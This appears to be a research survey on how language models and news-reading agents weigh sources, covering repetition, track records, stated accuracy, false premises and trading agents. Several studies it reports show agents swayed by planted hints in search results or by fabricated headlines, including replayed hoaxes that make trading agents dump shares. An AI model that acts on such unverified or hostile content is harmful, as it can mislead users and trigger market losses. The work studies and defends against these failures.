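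When one social media user's table appeared twice and the government's table once, the ranking reversed and all 13 models favoured the social media user. The repetition shifted their preferences by an average of 30 percentage points, although a second copy from the same source adds no evidence. Separate tables from two different users caused a similar shift of 34 points. But when one table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government.

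So the models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many sources supported it. An agent with this tendency could believe a false headline because its search results contain ten copies of it, and give too little weight to a single article that cites two independent witnesses.

Removing duplicates before the model reads them would solve the problem in this experiment, where the copies are identical. Duplicates are harder to remove from news because outlets rewrite what they copy, and Schuster and colleagues warn against removing repeated information without considering who supplied it. A system could instead merge the copies into one entry that lists every source and shows which outlets copied which.

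Schuster and colleagues also reduced the effect of repetition by training Gemma-3-4B, a small model, to keep its original answer when a table was repeated. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this training cut the effect from 33 points to 7 in conflicts between government and social media sources. The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of source, but it is unknown whether it carries over to real articles.

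Most models also tended to choose an answer when two tables conflicted. Nine of the 13 gave the option "Can't be answered" an average probability of 20% or less, even when neither table had a source and there was no way to tell which was right. An agent facing two conflicting first reports therefore needs an explicit option to wait, and its developers need to test whether the model ever uses it.

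### Telling a model to ignore the source

Instructions not to favour particular sources often fail. In the AllSides experiment, such an instruction did little to reduce the models' preferences and sometimes strengthened them. Schuster and colleagues told models that repetition shouldn't influence their choice, which helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. In Song and colleagues' experiment, saying that a product's web address had nothing to do with its price changed the results by about one point.

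Instructions that give the model another basis for choosing seem to work better. Telling the models that the less favoured shop was usually cheap cut the favoured shop's share of choices by 7 to 23 percentage points. In a test by Khan and colleagues, telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest Amazon seller from 48% to 70%.

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) found a larger effect in models that read images of news pages. The study paired the names of well-known outlets with well-sourced and poorly sourced versions of the same article. In the model it examined most closely, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the outlet influenced credibility judgements 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the outlet's influence by 89%. But ignoring the outlet is usually the wrong goal for breaking news,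 since the page may contain little evidence to judge.

### Do these results conflict?

A model's choice between two products can depend heavily on a shop's name, while its answer to a factual question barely depends on whether the source is reliable. Differences between the tasks explain at least part of this contrast.

The most important difference is probably whether the model already has an answer. Suppose a good outlet's report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a poor outlet's has 1. If the two outlets contradict each other about a fictional person, the model has nothing else to go on and should choose the good outlet's answer every time. But if the model is 95% sure of its own answer, a contradiction from the good outlet lowers its confidence only to 86%. Its best answer stays the same, so Learn2Discern would record no change for either outlet. Models kept their first answer in about 48%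 of the benchmark's trials. This can't be the whole explanation, because when models did change their answers, the site's reliability still made little difference to how far they moved.

The outlet's influence also depends on the question. Liao and Cao asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", to which the outlet's name is clearly relevant. When they asked the same model whether the article cited specific named sources, the outlet had almost no influence. Learn2Discern asks for a number, and its standard prompt doesn't mention credibility. Prompting the model to think about the source helped only a little.

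Some sources are also easier to tell apart than others. Liao and Cao used eight famous outlets, from *The New York Times* to the *National Enquirer*, and the model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings. Schuster and colleagues' models could tell a civil registry from an anonymous account by name alone. Learn2Discern includes many little-known sites and shows only one at a time, so there is no contrasting source to make reliability stand out.

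Finally, the studies measure different things. Khan et al. and Song et al. measured how strongly source names affect a model's choices, but didn't test whether the favoured sources were more accurate. A model that always chose the same outlet would show a very strong preference, even if that outlet were usually wrong. Only a measure like source discernment can show whether a model gives more weight to more reliable sources.

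So the results are compatible, but no experiment has yet changed these features one at a time. A useful test would pair reliable sites with unreliable ones from Learn2Discern's 132 and give the two sites in each pair conflicting claims about fictional facts. If models then sided with the reliable sites, their main weakness would be revising answers they already have. An agent reading breaking news often has no prior answer and several reports to compare, so the reputations its model has learned may matter more than Learn2Discern suggests. The agent is also likely to be reading many copies of the same report.

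## Do language models use a track record they are shown?

An agent can record how often each source has been right and put that record in the prompt next to the source's new report, so a developer doesn't have to rely on the reputations the model learned in training. This helps only if the record affects the model's answer, and many models can read the record correctly but then answer without using it.

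### Recognising the better source and relying on it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested the two abilities separately in *What Counts as Evidence?*. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios about everyday facts, such as whether a reference binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. In the main test, two sources disagree, and the prompt lists eight earlier reports by each source and what a trusted check later found. One source was right 7 times out of 8, and the other 4 times, which is chance level on a two-way question.

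In separate conversations, each model answered which source had the better record and which location the evidence supported. The researchers then exchanged the two histories, kept everything else the same and asked again. The swap effect is how many percentage points more often a model chooses an answer when the source behind it has the better record. These are the results for eight of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

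| Model | Identified the better source | Swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

All eight nearly always knew which source was better, but their swap effects covered the whole range from 0 to 100.

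With a uniform prior, the beta-binomial estimates of the two sources' accuracy are 80% and 50%, so their likelihood ratios are 4 and 1. If both locations were equally likely beforehand, the better source's answer has an 80% chance of being right. A model that must choose should pick that answer every time, which would give a swap effect of 100.

GPT-6 Sol's 100 points show that the record decides its choice, but not that it gives the record the right weight. A model would get the same score whether it gave the better source's answer a 51% or a 100% probability. The weight matters when there is other evidence. If the binder had a 90% chance of being in the upper cabinet, the better source's report that it was in the lower one would raise the probability of the lower cabinet from 10% to only 31%. The model should then side with the worse source, but one that always follows the better record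 would not.

A low swap effect isn't always an error, because the prompts also include a trusted record of the item's earlier state. A model that gave this record enough weight could reasonably keep its answer whichever source had the better history. This defence is less convincing for Qwen3.5-27B, which also responded to an irrelevant detail. Its choices changed by 44 points depending on the order in which the prompt presented the information. GPT-5.4 does seem to weigh evidence other than a source's history, since its choices shifted by 75 points when two reports came from separate original observations instead of the same one.

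Recognising the better record is also easier than working out each source's exact score. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly 99% of the time but gave both sources' exact scores only 54.5% of the time. When both sources had been right 7 times out of 8, it never recognised that their records were equal.

### Getting a model to use the record

Zhang and colleagues then tried to increase the swap effect in three Qwen models without giving them any new evidence. Just before the final question, they added one of four passages to the prompt. The table gives the swap effect in percentage points across all 500 scenarios.

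| Added passage | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised as a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped both larger models, while arranging them as a ledger made no clear further difference. The weighting rule helped most. It told the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when events happened, but didn't tell it which answer to choose. Since these additions contained no new evidence, it is unlikely that the two models originally disregarded the histories because they had judged other evidence to be stronger.

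Telling models to consider reliability had much less effect in the Learn2Discern experiment with real news sites. One likely reason is that those models had to estimate each site's reliability themselves, whereas here the prompt included the track record.

The same treatment doesn't work on every model. Qwen3.5-9B still didn't use the histories, although the weighting rule made it respond more to whether reports were independent. In another test, adding only the sources' exact scores raised the swap effect to about 22 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 23 in Qwen3.6-27B, but left it at zero in the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Developers therefore need to repeat the swap test whenever they change the agent's model.

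A model that uses a record may still give it the wrong weight, and the weight can depend on how the prompt presents the record. *Same Answer, Different Future* demonstrates this with coin tosses. Nine models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, received either a list of 64 tosses or just the numbers of heads and tails, followed by new tosses. The less a model's estimate moved, the more weight it gave to the old evidence.

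An ideal reasoner would give the 64 old tosses the same weight as 64 new ones, whether they were shown as a list or as a summary. Depending on the model, the list got the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses and the summary got the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. If the tosses were a source's past reports, a model that gave the summary the weight of 9 reports would stop relying on a good source after a few mistakes, and one that gave it the weight of 151 would be slow to adjust when the source got worse.

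When a reasoning step first wrote out the counts, the weights came close to correct, at 58 to 67 in either format, but the models' answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. Having an ordinary program count a source's hits and misses is safer than leaving the counting to the model.

### How far should a stated accuracy move a belief?

If the prompt states only that a source is right with probability r, the likelihood ratio of its answer to a question with two possible answers is r/(1 − r). With four possible answers, the same accuracy is stronger evidence, because the source's errors are divided among three wrong answers.

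Suppose the source names answer C. If C is correct, the source names it with probability r. If another answer is correct, the source errs with probability 1 − r, and if it is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong answers, it names C with probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, so the log-odds of C should change by

log(3r / (1 − r))

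This is zero at r = 25%, which is chance level for four options. Below 25% it is negative, so the model should become less likely to choose C. A source that is right half the time has a ratio of 3 here but would be uninformative on a two-way question.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared two small models' behavior against this formula, using multiple-choice knowledge questions. The prompt described an independent predictor that was right with a stated probability and otherwise picked a wrong option uniformly at random, then gave its prediction. They sampled each model's answer at least 200 times per question, with and without this hint, to measure how far the log-odds of the predicted answer moved.

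| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| 5% | −1.8 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 25% | 0 | +1.6 | +2.7 |
| 50% | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| 75% | +2.2 | +1.7 | +3.3 |
| 95% | +4.0 | +1.9 | +4.0 |
| 100% | +∞ | +2.1 | +4.4 |

Both models moved towards the hint at every stated accuracy. Even when the source was described as always wrong, Qwen chose the source's answer 79% of the time and Gemma 73%, both up from 49% without the hint.

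The models responded to the stated accuracy, but far too weakly. As the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the correct likelihood ratio grows by a factor of 361, while the models' shifts correspond to a factor of about 4 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. Gemma therefore trusts a source too much when it is right half the time and too little when it is right three-quarters of the time. Qwen's shift is correct at 95%, but this looks like a coincidence, since it is wrong at every lower accuracy in the table.

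The formula treats the stated accuracy as true, whereas a model might discount it. But discounting a statement that a source is always wrong would hardly justify tripling or quadrupling the odds of the answer that source names. The models did respond to explicit negative evidence. When a professor said that the answer was *not* C, the log-odds of C fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But they failed to infer from a source's low accuracy that its claim was probably false.

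### Why a dog's opinion counts

In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues told three small models that "a professor", "my friend" or "my dog" thought a particular option was the answer, without giving any accuracy figures for the source. On average, each source's hint moved the log-odds of that answer by about the same amount, whether the model had originally given it a probability of 10%, 90% or something in between.

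A model should respond this way to a source with a fixed likelihood ratio, so the form of the response is right even if its size is not. The size of the shift in log-odds implies an accuracy for the source. In Qwen, the dog's opinion moved the log-odds by 2.40 on average, a likelihood ratio of about 11. Solving 3r/(1 − r) = 11, where r is the source's accuracy, gives 79%. A friend's opinion moved the log-odds by almost exactly as much as the dog's. The professor's opinion moved them by 3.86, which implies an accuracy of 94%.

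The shift varies widely between questions. When a dog's hint was unusually persuasive on a question, a friend's hint usually was too, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 across the three models. Guo and colleagues therefore describe the shift as the sum of two parts, one that depends on the source and one that depends on how easily the model can be swayed on that question. If a source's accuracy is fixed, it does not justify the second part.

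The habit of following hints could come from training. In reinforcement learning, developers often reward certain answers while penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If choosing the hinted answer earns a reward R and the penalty has weight β, the best strategy is to add R/β to the log-odds of that answer, whatever the question and whoever gave the hint. With R = 1 and β = 0.6, this adds 1.67, as if every source had a likelihood ratio of about 5. Developers can reward hint-following by accident, because human raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with them to answers that are true.

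That calculation compares a model's answers to the same hinted question before and after training. The dog experiment instead compared one trained model's answers with and without the hint, and training can change both sets of answers. To see the combined effect, the researchers trained a tiny model on an artificial task with two sources, one worthless and one informative, and rewarded it equally for following either. After training, the worthless source substantially influenced the model's answers, though less than the informative one did.

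This shows that reward training can produce such a habit, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma. The researchers had no access to those models' training, and they chose which stage of the tiny model's training to analyse because the results at that stage resembled the real models' results. All the real models in the study have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently, as Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Sol suggest.

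Explicit warnings reduced the influence of hints without removing it. When the hint was attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", both models still moved towards it by about 0.44 on average. The researchers also placed hints in a passage presented as a search result from a question-and-answer website, as an agent with a search tool might see them. These hints moved Qwen's log-odds by 3.7 for the professor and 2.0 for the dog. Warning the model that the passage was untrusted and that it shouldn't rely on the passage's answer reduced the shifts to 1.7 and 1.0. With small models, removing a worthless source's report from the prompt would be safer than including it with a warning.

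People also find it hard to disregard a bad adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants relied less on an unreliable language model's advice if they learned the true answers after each round. Without this feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them as often as one that had been right. Even with feedback, their reliance fell to around chance level only when they were already very confident in their own answers.

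### Does a record carry over to another subject?

A source's record may cover a different subject from its new report. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested six models on such a case. The prompt describes an invented village where two men forecast the state of the river each week. A 20-week log shows that one was right 18 times and the other 10 times. One of them then explains an event in the village, and the model estimates the probability that the explanation is true. Guan measured how many points higher this estimate was when the better forecaster gave the explanation than when the other did.

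All six models used the record for new river forecasts, with differences of 16 to 41 points. Five of them also applied it to natural explanations of other events, such as the claim that a summer fever started in the goat pens, with differences of 18 to 30 points. When the claim was that spirits had sent the fever, the same five showed differences of 6 points or less. The sixth model, Llama-3.3-70B, barely used the record for anything except the river.

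The models' very low starting probability for spirits leaves less room for a source to make a difference, but it can't be the whole explanation. With a uniform prior, the better forecaster's likelihood ratio is 6.3 and the other's is 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the spirit explanations a 3.7% chance when nobody endorsed them. If the model had fully counted the river record, the better forecaster's endorsement should have raised this to about 20%, but the probabilities it gave after each man's endorsement differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

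Guan also told the models that they had lived all their lives in a village where everyone knew that spirits existed. This raised the starting probability of the spirit explanations to between 26% and 63%. Four of the five models still applied the record much more to natural causes than to spirits. The gap disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B, so the low starting probability may explain that model's earlier result.

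A record can reasonably lose influence on a distant subject, but how much it should lose is debatable. Skill at predicting river levels isn't obviously evidence of knowing about fevers, although it might indicate a careful observer. In the version with the lifelong villager, Haiku gave natural explanations a 39% chance when nobody endorsed them. If the record had transferred fully, the difference between the forecasters would have been about 41 points. The actual difference was 25, which seems generous for such a distant subject. An agent that behaved this way might trust a sports reporter's good record too readily when the reporter posts about a bank failure.

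The forecaster's account of his method also changed how much his record influenced the models. In some prompts, the better forecaster said he read a marked post in the water, and in others he said a river spirit showed him what would happen. His log was identical in both cases, but crediting the spirit reduced his advantage on natural explanations in every model, by 5 to 18 points. It didn't make him much more persuasive about spirits, except to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the version where spirits existed.

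A forecaster's method can be good evidence of where his track record applies. Someone who reads a gauge knows about water levels, while one who credits a spirit may be poor at identifying causes. However, the models had only the forecaster's word for how he worked. An agent that extends trust because a source describes a respectable method is relying on a claim any source can make.

### From belief to action

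Whether an agent should consult a source depends on more than the source's reliability. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested nine models and found that the same source could improve a model's accuracy on questions where the model was weak and reduce it where the model was strong. No rule based only on the source was best for any of the models.

Always consulting the source was still a good simple policy. When the source was right 80% of the time and otherwise made only near misses, this policy was at most 9.5 percentage points less accurate than the best one, while never consulting the source was 18 to 35 points less accurate. A model that gave reports the right weight wouldn't lose accuracy on average by reading them, so the losses from consulting suggest that the models deferred too much on questions they could already answer.

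In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested language models' actions directly. Each of their 324 scenarios requires three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on its work, check it or pay for a backup. The prompt states all the probabilities and costs, so a program can work backwards from the last decision to calculate the best action at every point.

In one scenario, a partner may do three jobs, the first and third of type X and the second of type Y. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good at it. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time at a type it is bad at. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, in which case it is equally likely to be good or bad at X. For the last job, failure costs 12 and a backup costs 3.5.

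If the partner succeeds at the first job, the probability that it is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. The possible update lowers this to 72.5%, which gives a 73.5% chance of success at the last job. Relying on the partner would then cost 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, which is less than 3.5, so the agent should rely on it. If the partner fails at the first job, its chance of success at the last job is only 51%. Relying on it would then cost 5.88 on average, so the agent should buy the backup. The result of the Y job shouldn't affect this decision.

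GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios, or 96.9%. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios. Each model attempted each scenario only once, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. At least one current model can therefore do such calculations when the prompt states every probability. An agent reading breaking news would have to estimate those probabilities first.

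Several of the other models responded to evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In one scenario, a partner has just completed a job under a basic contract. The best choice is to keep that contract if the work passed its quality check, and to switch to a more expensive one that rewards good performance if it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after a pass, and an even more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. Both choices were wrong, but a test that checked only whether their behaviour changed would have passed both models.

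The models also bought too many checks. In one scenario, an archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source before relying on it. The expected total cost is 10.0086 without the test and 10.2624 with it, including the fee. The test reduces the other expected costs by only 0.0462, so buying it loses about 0.25 on average. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it.

A test that changes a later decision one time in ten, and saves 0.46 when it does, is worth 0.046 on average. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests had no value even before subtracting the fee, because no result could have improved a later decision.

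Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying. Of the 42 scenarios where buying a test was the best choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped it in 8 and Qwen3.8-27B in 5. Haiku also bought 21 unnecessary tests, so making it generally more or less willing to buy tests would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

Giving a model the correct probabilities doesn't reliably fix its decisions. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang added the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, updated for everything that had happened so far. When they compared decisions made with and without these probabilities after the same history, GPT-6 Luna had corrected four errors and made three new ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had corrected six and made five new ones. These models' mistakes therefore came from how they chose an action as well as from their beliefs about the partner.

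An agent's choices also determine what it learns about its sources. In another scenario, two advisers recommend different routes. Reserving both routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, slightly less than the 1.860 for following one adviser. But an agent that reserves both learns only whether at least one route worked, not which adviser was right. Over all three steps, the average cost is 8.68 for following one adviser and 9.28 for reserving both. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reserved both routes.

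GPT-5.6 Sol made the best first choice in all 15 scenarios with this kind of trade-off, while Sonnet did so once and Haiku never did. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, Sonnet always bought an explicit audit when that was the best choice, but it never chose the way of working that would have provided similar information. Overlooking the information that a way of working provides could also stop an agent from building a track record at all. For example, a security agent that erases every server after an alarm may destroy the evidence of whether the alarm was real.

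## What do agents do with live news, logs and alerts?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the model the reports. A working agent has to find its own reports, decide how far to believe them and then act. It can fail because it never finds a good source, gives a source the wrong weight, or risks too much on a report that may be false. A source's track record mainly helps with the weighting. It can't make up for an article that the search tool never fetched or stop an agent from selling everything on a doubtful headline.

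### Finding a good source

By early 2026, the best chatbots could answer most questions about the day's news when a reputable outlet had covered the story. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 questions over two weeks in February. Each question had five answer options and asked for a detail from that day's BBC reporting in one of six languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, and Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also scored above 90%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. These scores somewhat overstate the chatbots' ability, because removing the answer options in a one-day check cut average accuracy from 87% to about 70%.

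Most of the errors came from the search. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39%, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 33% it had used a source on the same topic that gave different details. It had misread the right source in only 3%, and had overruled what it read with its own reasoning in 8%. The chatbot contributes to the search errors along with the search engine, since it writes the queries and chooses among the results.

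A track record would not have prevented many of these errors. In one case, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. The test counts this as wrong because the BBC article is its answer key, although the industry site's figure may measure something slightly different. Either way, the chatbot had read only one of the two sources, so it couldn't compare their reliability.

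All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89–91% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear.

Legal restrictions also limit which sources an agent can read, and a high reliability rating doesn't help if the agent can't open the source. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from copying its pages without permission, and Suzgun and colleagues think the differences partly reflect how far each company complies.

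### When the question contains the false report

A user's question can itself make a claim about the news. Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in questions about US and Canadian news, for example by crediting a figure to the wrong organisation, and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". Four chatbots that had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions scored 19–70% on the altered ones. The table combines figures from the paper and from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers.

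| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

Guessing among six options would score about 17%. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet often identified the mistake but still gave a wrong answer. Similarly, some models in the track-record experiments identified the better source but didn't rely on it.

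A user's question about an event is some evidence that the event happened, but it is weak evidence for any particular detail, because people misremember details. The chatbots assumed the details were correct and searched for information that fitted them. A false premise can therefore affect which sources an agent finds as well as how it weights them. An agent could guard against this by first searching for the event without the user's details, then comparing what it finds with the question.

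These results come from 100 English questions per model, all altered by the same method. They show how badly a chatbot can do, but ordinary users' mistakes may mislead it less often.

### False claims before and after a fact-check

Two tests from 2026 seem to disagree about how well chatbots handle false claims that are already circulating. The more favourable one is *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which the US broadcaster NPR carried out with NewsGuard. In mid-July, they asked six popular chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their supporters, using one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true for each.

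The chatbots correctly rejected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a story unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, even though NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them.

Starting in February, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims the charity was about to debunk, and asked again after it published each article. Over five months they recorded 33 major errors before publication and six after. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all labelled a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, but their answers were correct after Full Fact published its article.

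Timing probably explains much of the difference. NPR's stories were up to seven months old and NewsGuard had already investigated each one, whereas Full Fact asked its first question before it had published its own rebuttal. Breaking news is closer to Full Fact's situation. This explanation is consistent with a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, which found that AI tools are inaccurate more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A chatbot that rejects an old falsehood may have found someone else's fact-check, which tells us little about how it would judge the original report.

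The tests differ in other ways. Full Fact mostly asked about pictures and videos, and OpenAI objected that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of supplying the files. Full Fact also used developer access, not the consumer apps. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when fact-checks were already available. Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it checked in total, so its 39 errors can't be converted to an error rate and compared with NPR's one-quarter.

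Before anyone has checked a claim, the best answer is often that it is unconfirmed. Chatbots have become less likely to say so. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025, as they gained web search. The share of answers repeating a falsehood almost doubled to 35%, which implies that it started at about 18% and that correct answers rose from about 51% to 65%. In net terms, about 17 points of false answers and 14 points of correct ones replaced the refusals. In Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard adds that the chatbots became more likely to amplify falsehoods during breaking news.

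Some answers in the NPR test weighed sources well. When asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data. Meta AI did worse with a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. It credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph. A reader who needs to act quickly should see that warning first.

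### Revising a forecast as news arrives

A forecasting agent has to move its probability by the right amount, which is harder than accepting or rejecting a claim. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built 1,613 pairs of news and questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Each model gave one probability as of the question's opening date and another after reading a later news item. The researchers compared this change with how the Metaculus users' combined forecast moved over the same period.

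The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and they mostly changed their probabilities too little. The best one agreed with the crowd on whether the probability had risen, fallen or stayed the same in only 35% of cases. When asked for the direction instead of a probability, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

Giving the models every news item since the question opened didn't help. The best model's agreement fell from 35% to 32%, and another's from 34% to 30%. The larger models became more likely to report a change when the crowd's forecast hadn't moved.

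This finding strengthens the case that the models really underreact. The crowd's forecast reflects everything that happened after the question opened, so a model that sees one news item should usually change its forecast less than the crowd does. Missing information explains less of that difference when a model sees the whole series. The answer format could still explain part of it, because the models stated probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which can't record a rise from 62% to 65%.

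Showing the models the crowd's forecast brought no measurable improvement either, although Metaculus has a good record and the models were scored against that same crowd. Larger models may do better, as they did in some of the track-record experiments. The study also doesn't show whether the models' forecasts became more accurate, since it never compares them with what happened.

### Trading on an unconfirmed headline

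In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a holding of 300 shares and asked each model to buy, sell or hold. Half of the prompts included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

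The researchers also replayed real hoaxes, including a fake press release from 2000 that wiped $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, a technology company, in 16 minutes. All three models sold their whole holding in every trial of that hoax. When shown the false tweet from AP's hijacked account, DeepSeek sold in 99% of trials and Gemini in 96%. But Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 trials that used either that tweet or a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and in 307 of them it wrote that the item needed confirmation.

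Luna usually sold on a report with no source and almost never on one from AP. Judged by the sources' track records, it should have sold more readily on the AP report. But the two cases differed in more than their source, because the unsourced report was about the company whose shares Luna held, while the AP tweet was about the White House. Memory of the real event can also affect such replays. When the tweet included President Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of trials, and in most of its other replies it identified the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax.

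In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena studied what makes a false report persuasive. Their main trading agent ran on GPT-4o mini. In every trial, one false claim about a company changed the agent's decision on one stock. When they removed either the mention of an official source or the signs of urgency, the claim never changed the decision. Describing a false report as unconfirmed reduced its effect by 60–80%.

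The agent's only evidence that an official source was involved was the report itself, so the mention should hardly have changed the likelihood ratio. A filter that blocked every report with such features would also block genuine breaking news, so the agent still has to check provenance separately.

False reports still misled more capable models, though less often. GPT-4o changed its decision in 93% of trials with the two most persuasive false reports, and GPT-5 in 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored all false reports when the prompt marked them as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when they appeared as ordinary headlines. The 46% figure is more useful because false news isn't marked as false in practice. With ordinary headlines, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed their decisions in 60–72% of trials.

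Adding more agents helped when several analyst agents reported to one agent that made the trade, but not when the agents debated. False reports changed 9% of decisions in the first arrangement and 74% in the second. It is unclear whether the first arrangement would also ignore true news. Without false reports, it traded only one of the eight stocks, too few to detect a small increase in inaction.

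Published designs for trading agents rarely include obvious safeguards. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none that both checked where a report came from and required a second source. None of the seven systems with released code enforced a limit on losses or position size outside the language model. These are research prototypes that don't send real orders, so anyone who connects one to a brokerage account has to add the limits.

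### When many agents read the same feed

Selling on a doubtful report can be reasonable for one small investor, who can often buy the shares back. It becomes expensive when many agents sell at once, because they push down the price for each other. To measure this effect, Wang and Saxena took the decisions they had recorded from each model and simulated a market in which hundreds of agents followed them.

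The false headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With 200 agents following DeepSeek's decisions, the price fell at least 5% below the stock's true value in 92% of runs. With 300 agents, the price fell that far in every run, whichever model they followed. The table shows the deepest fall in price, averaged across runs, with 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline, after a large sale by another trader, and in a crash that other traders had started.

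| Safeguard | False headline | Large sale | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| AI agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Ten-minute halt after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Requiring a second source works against the false headline but doesn't help when agents react to prices. The rule appears to have no downside here because the simulated headline never gets a second source and the table includes no true news. It also fails if agents mistake a copy of the headline for independent confirmation. When half of the 400 agents made this mistake, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Combining the halt with the loss and position limits prevented all of these crashes.

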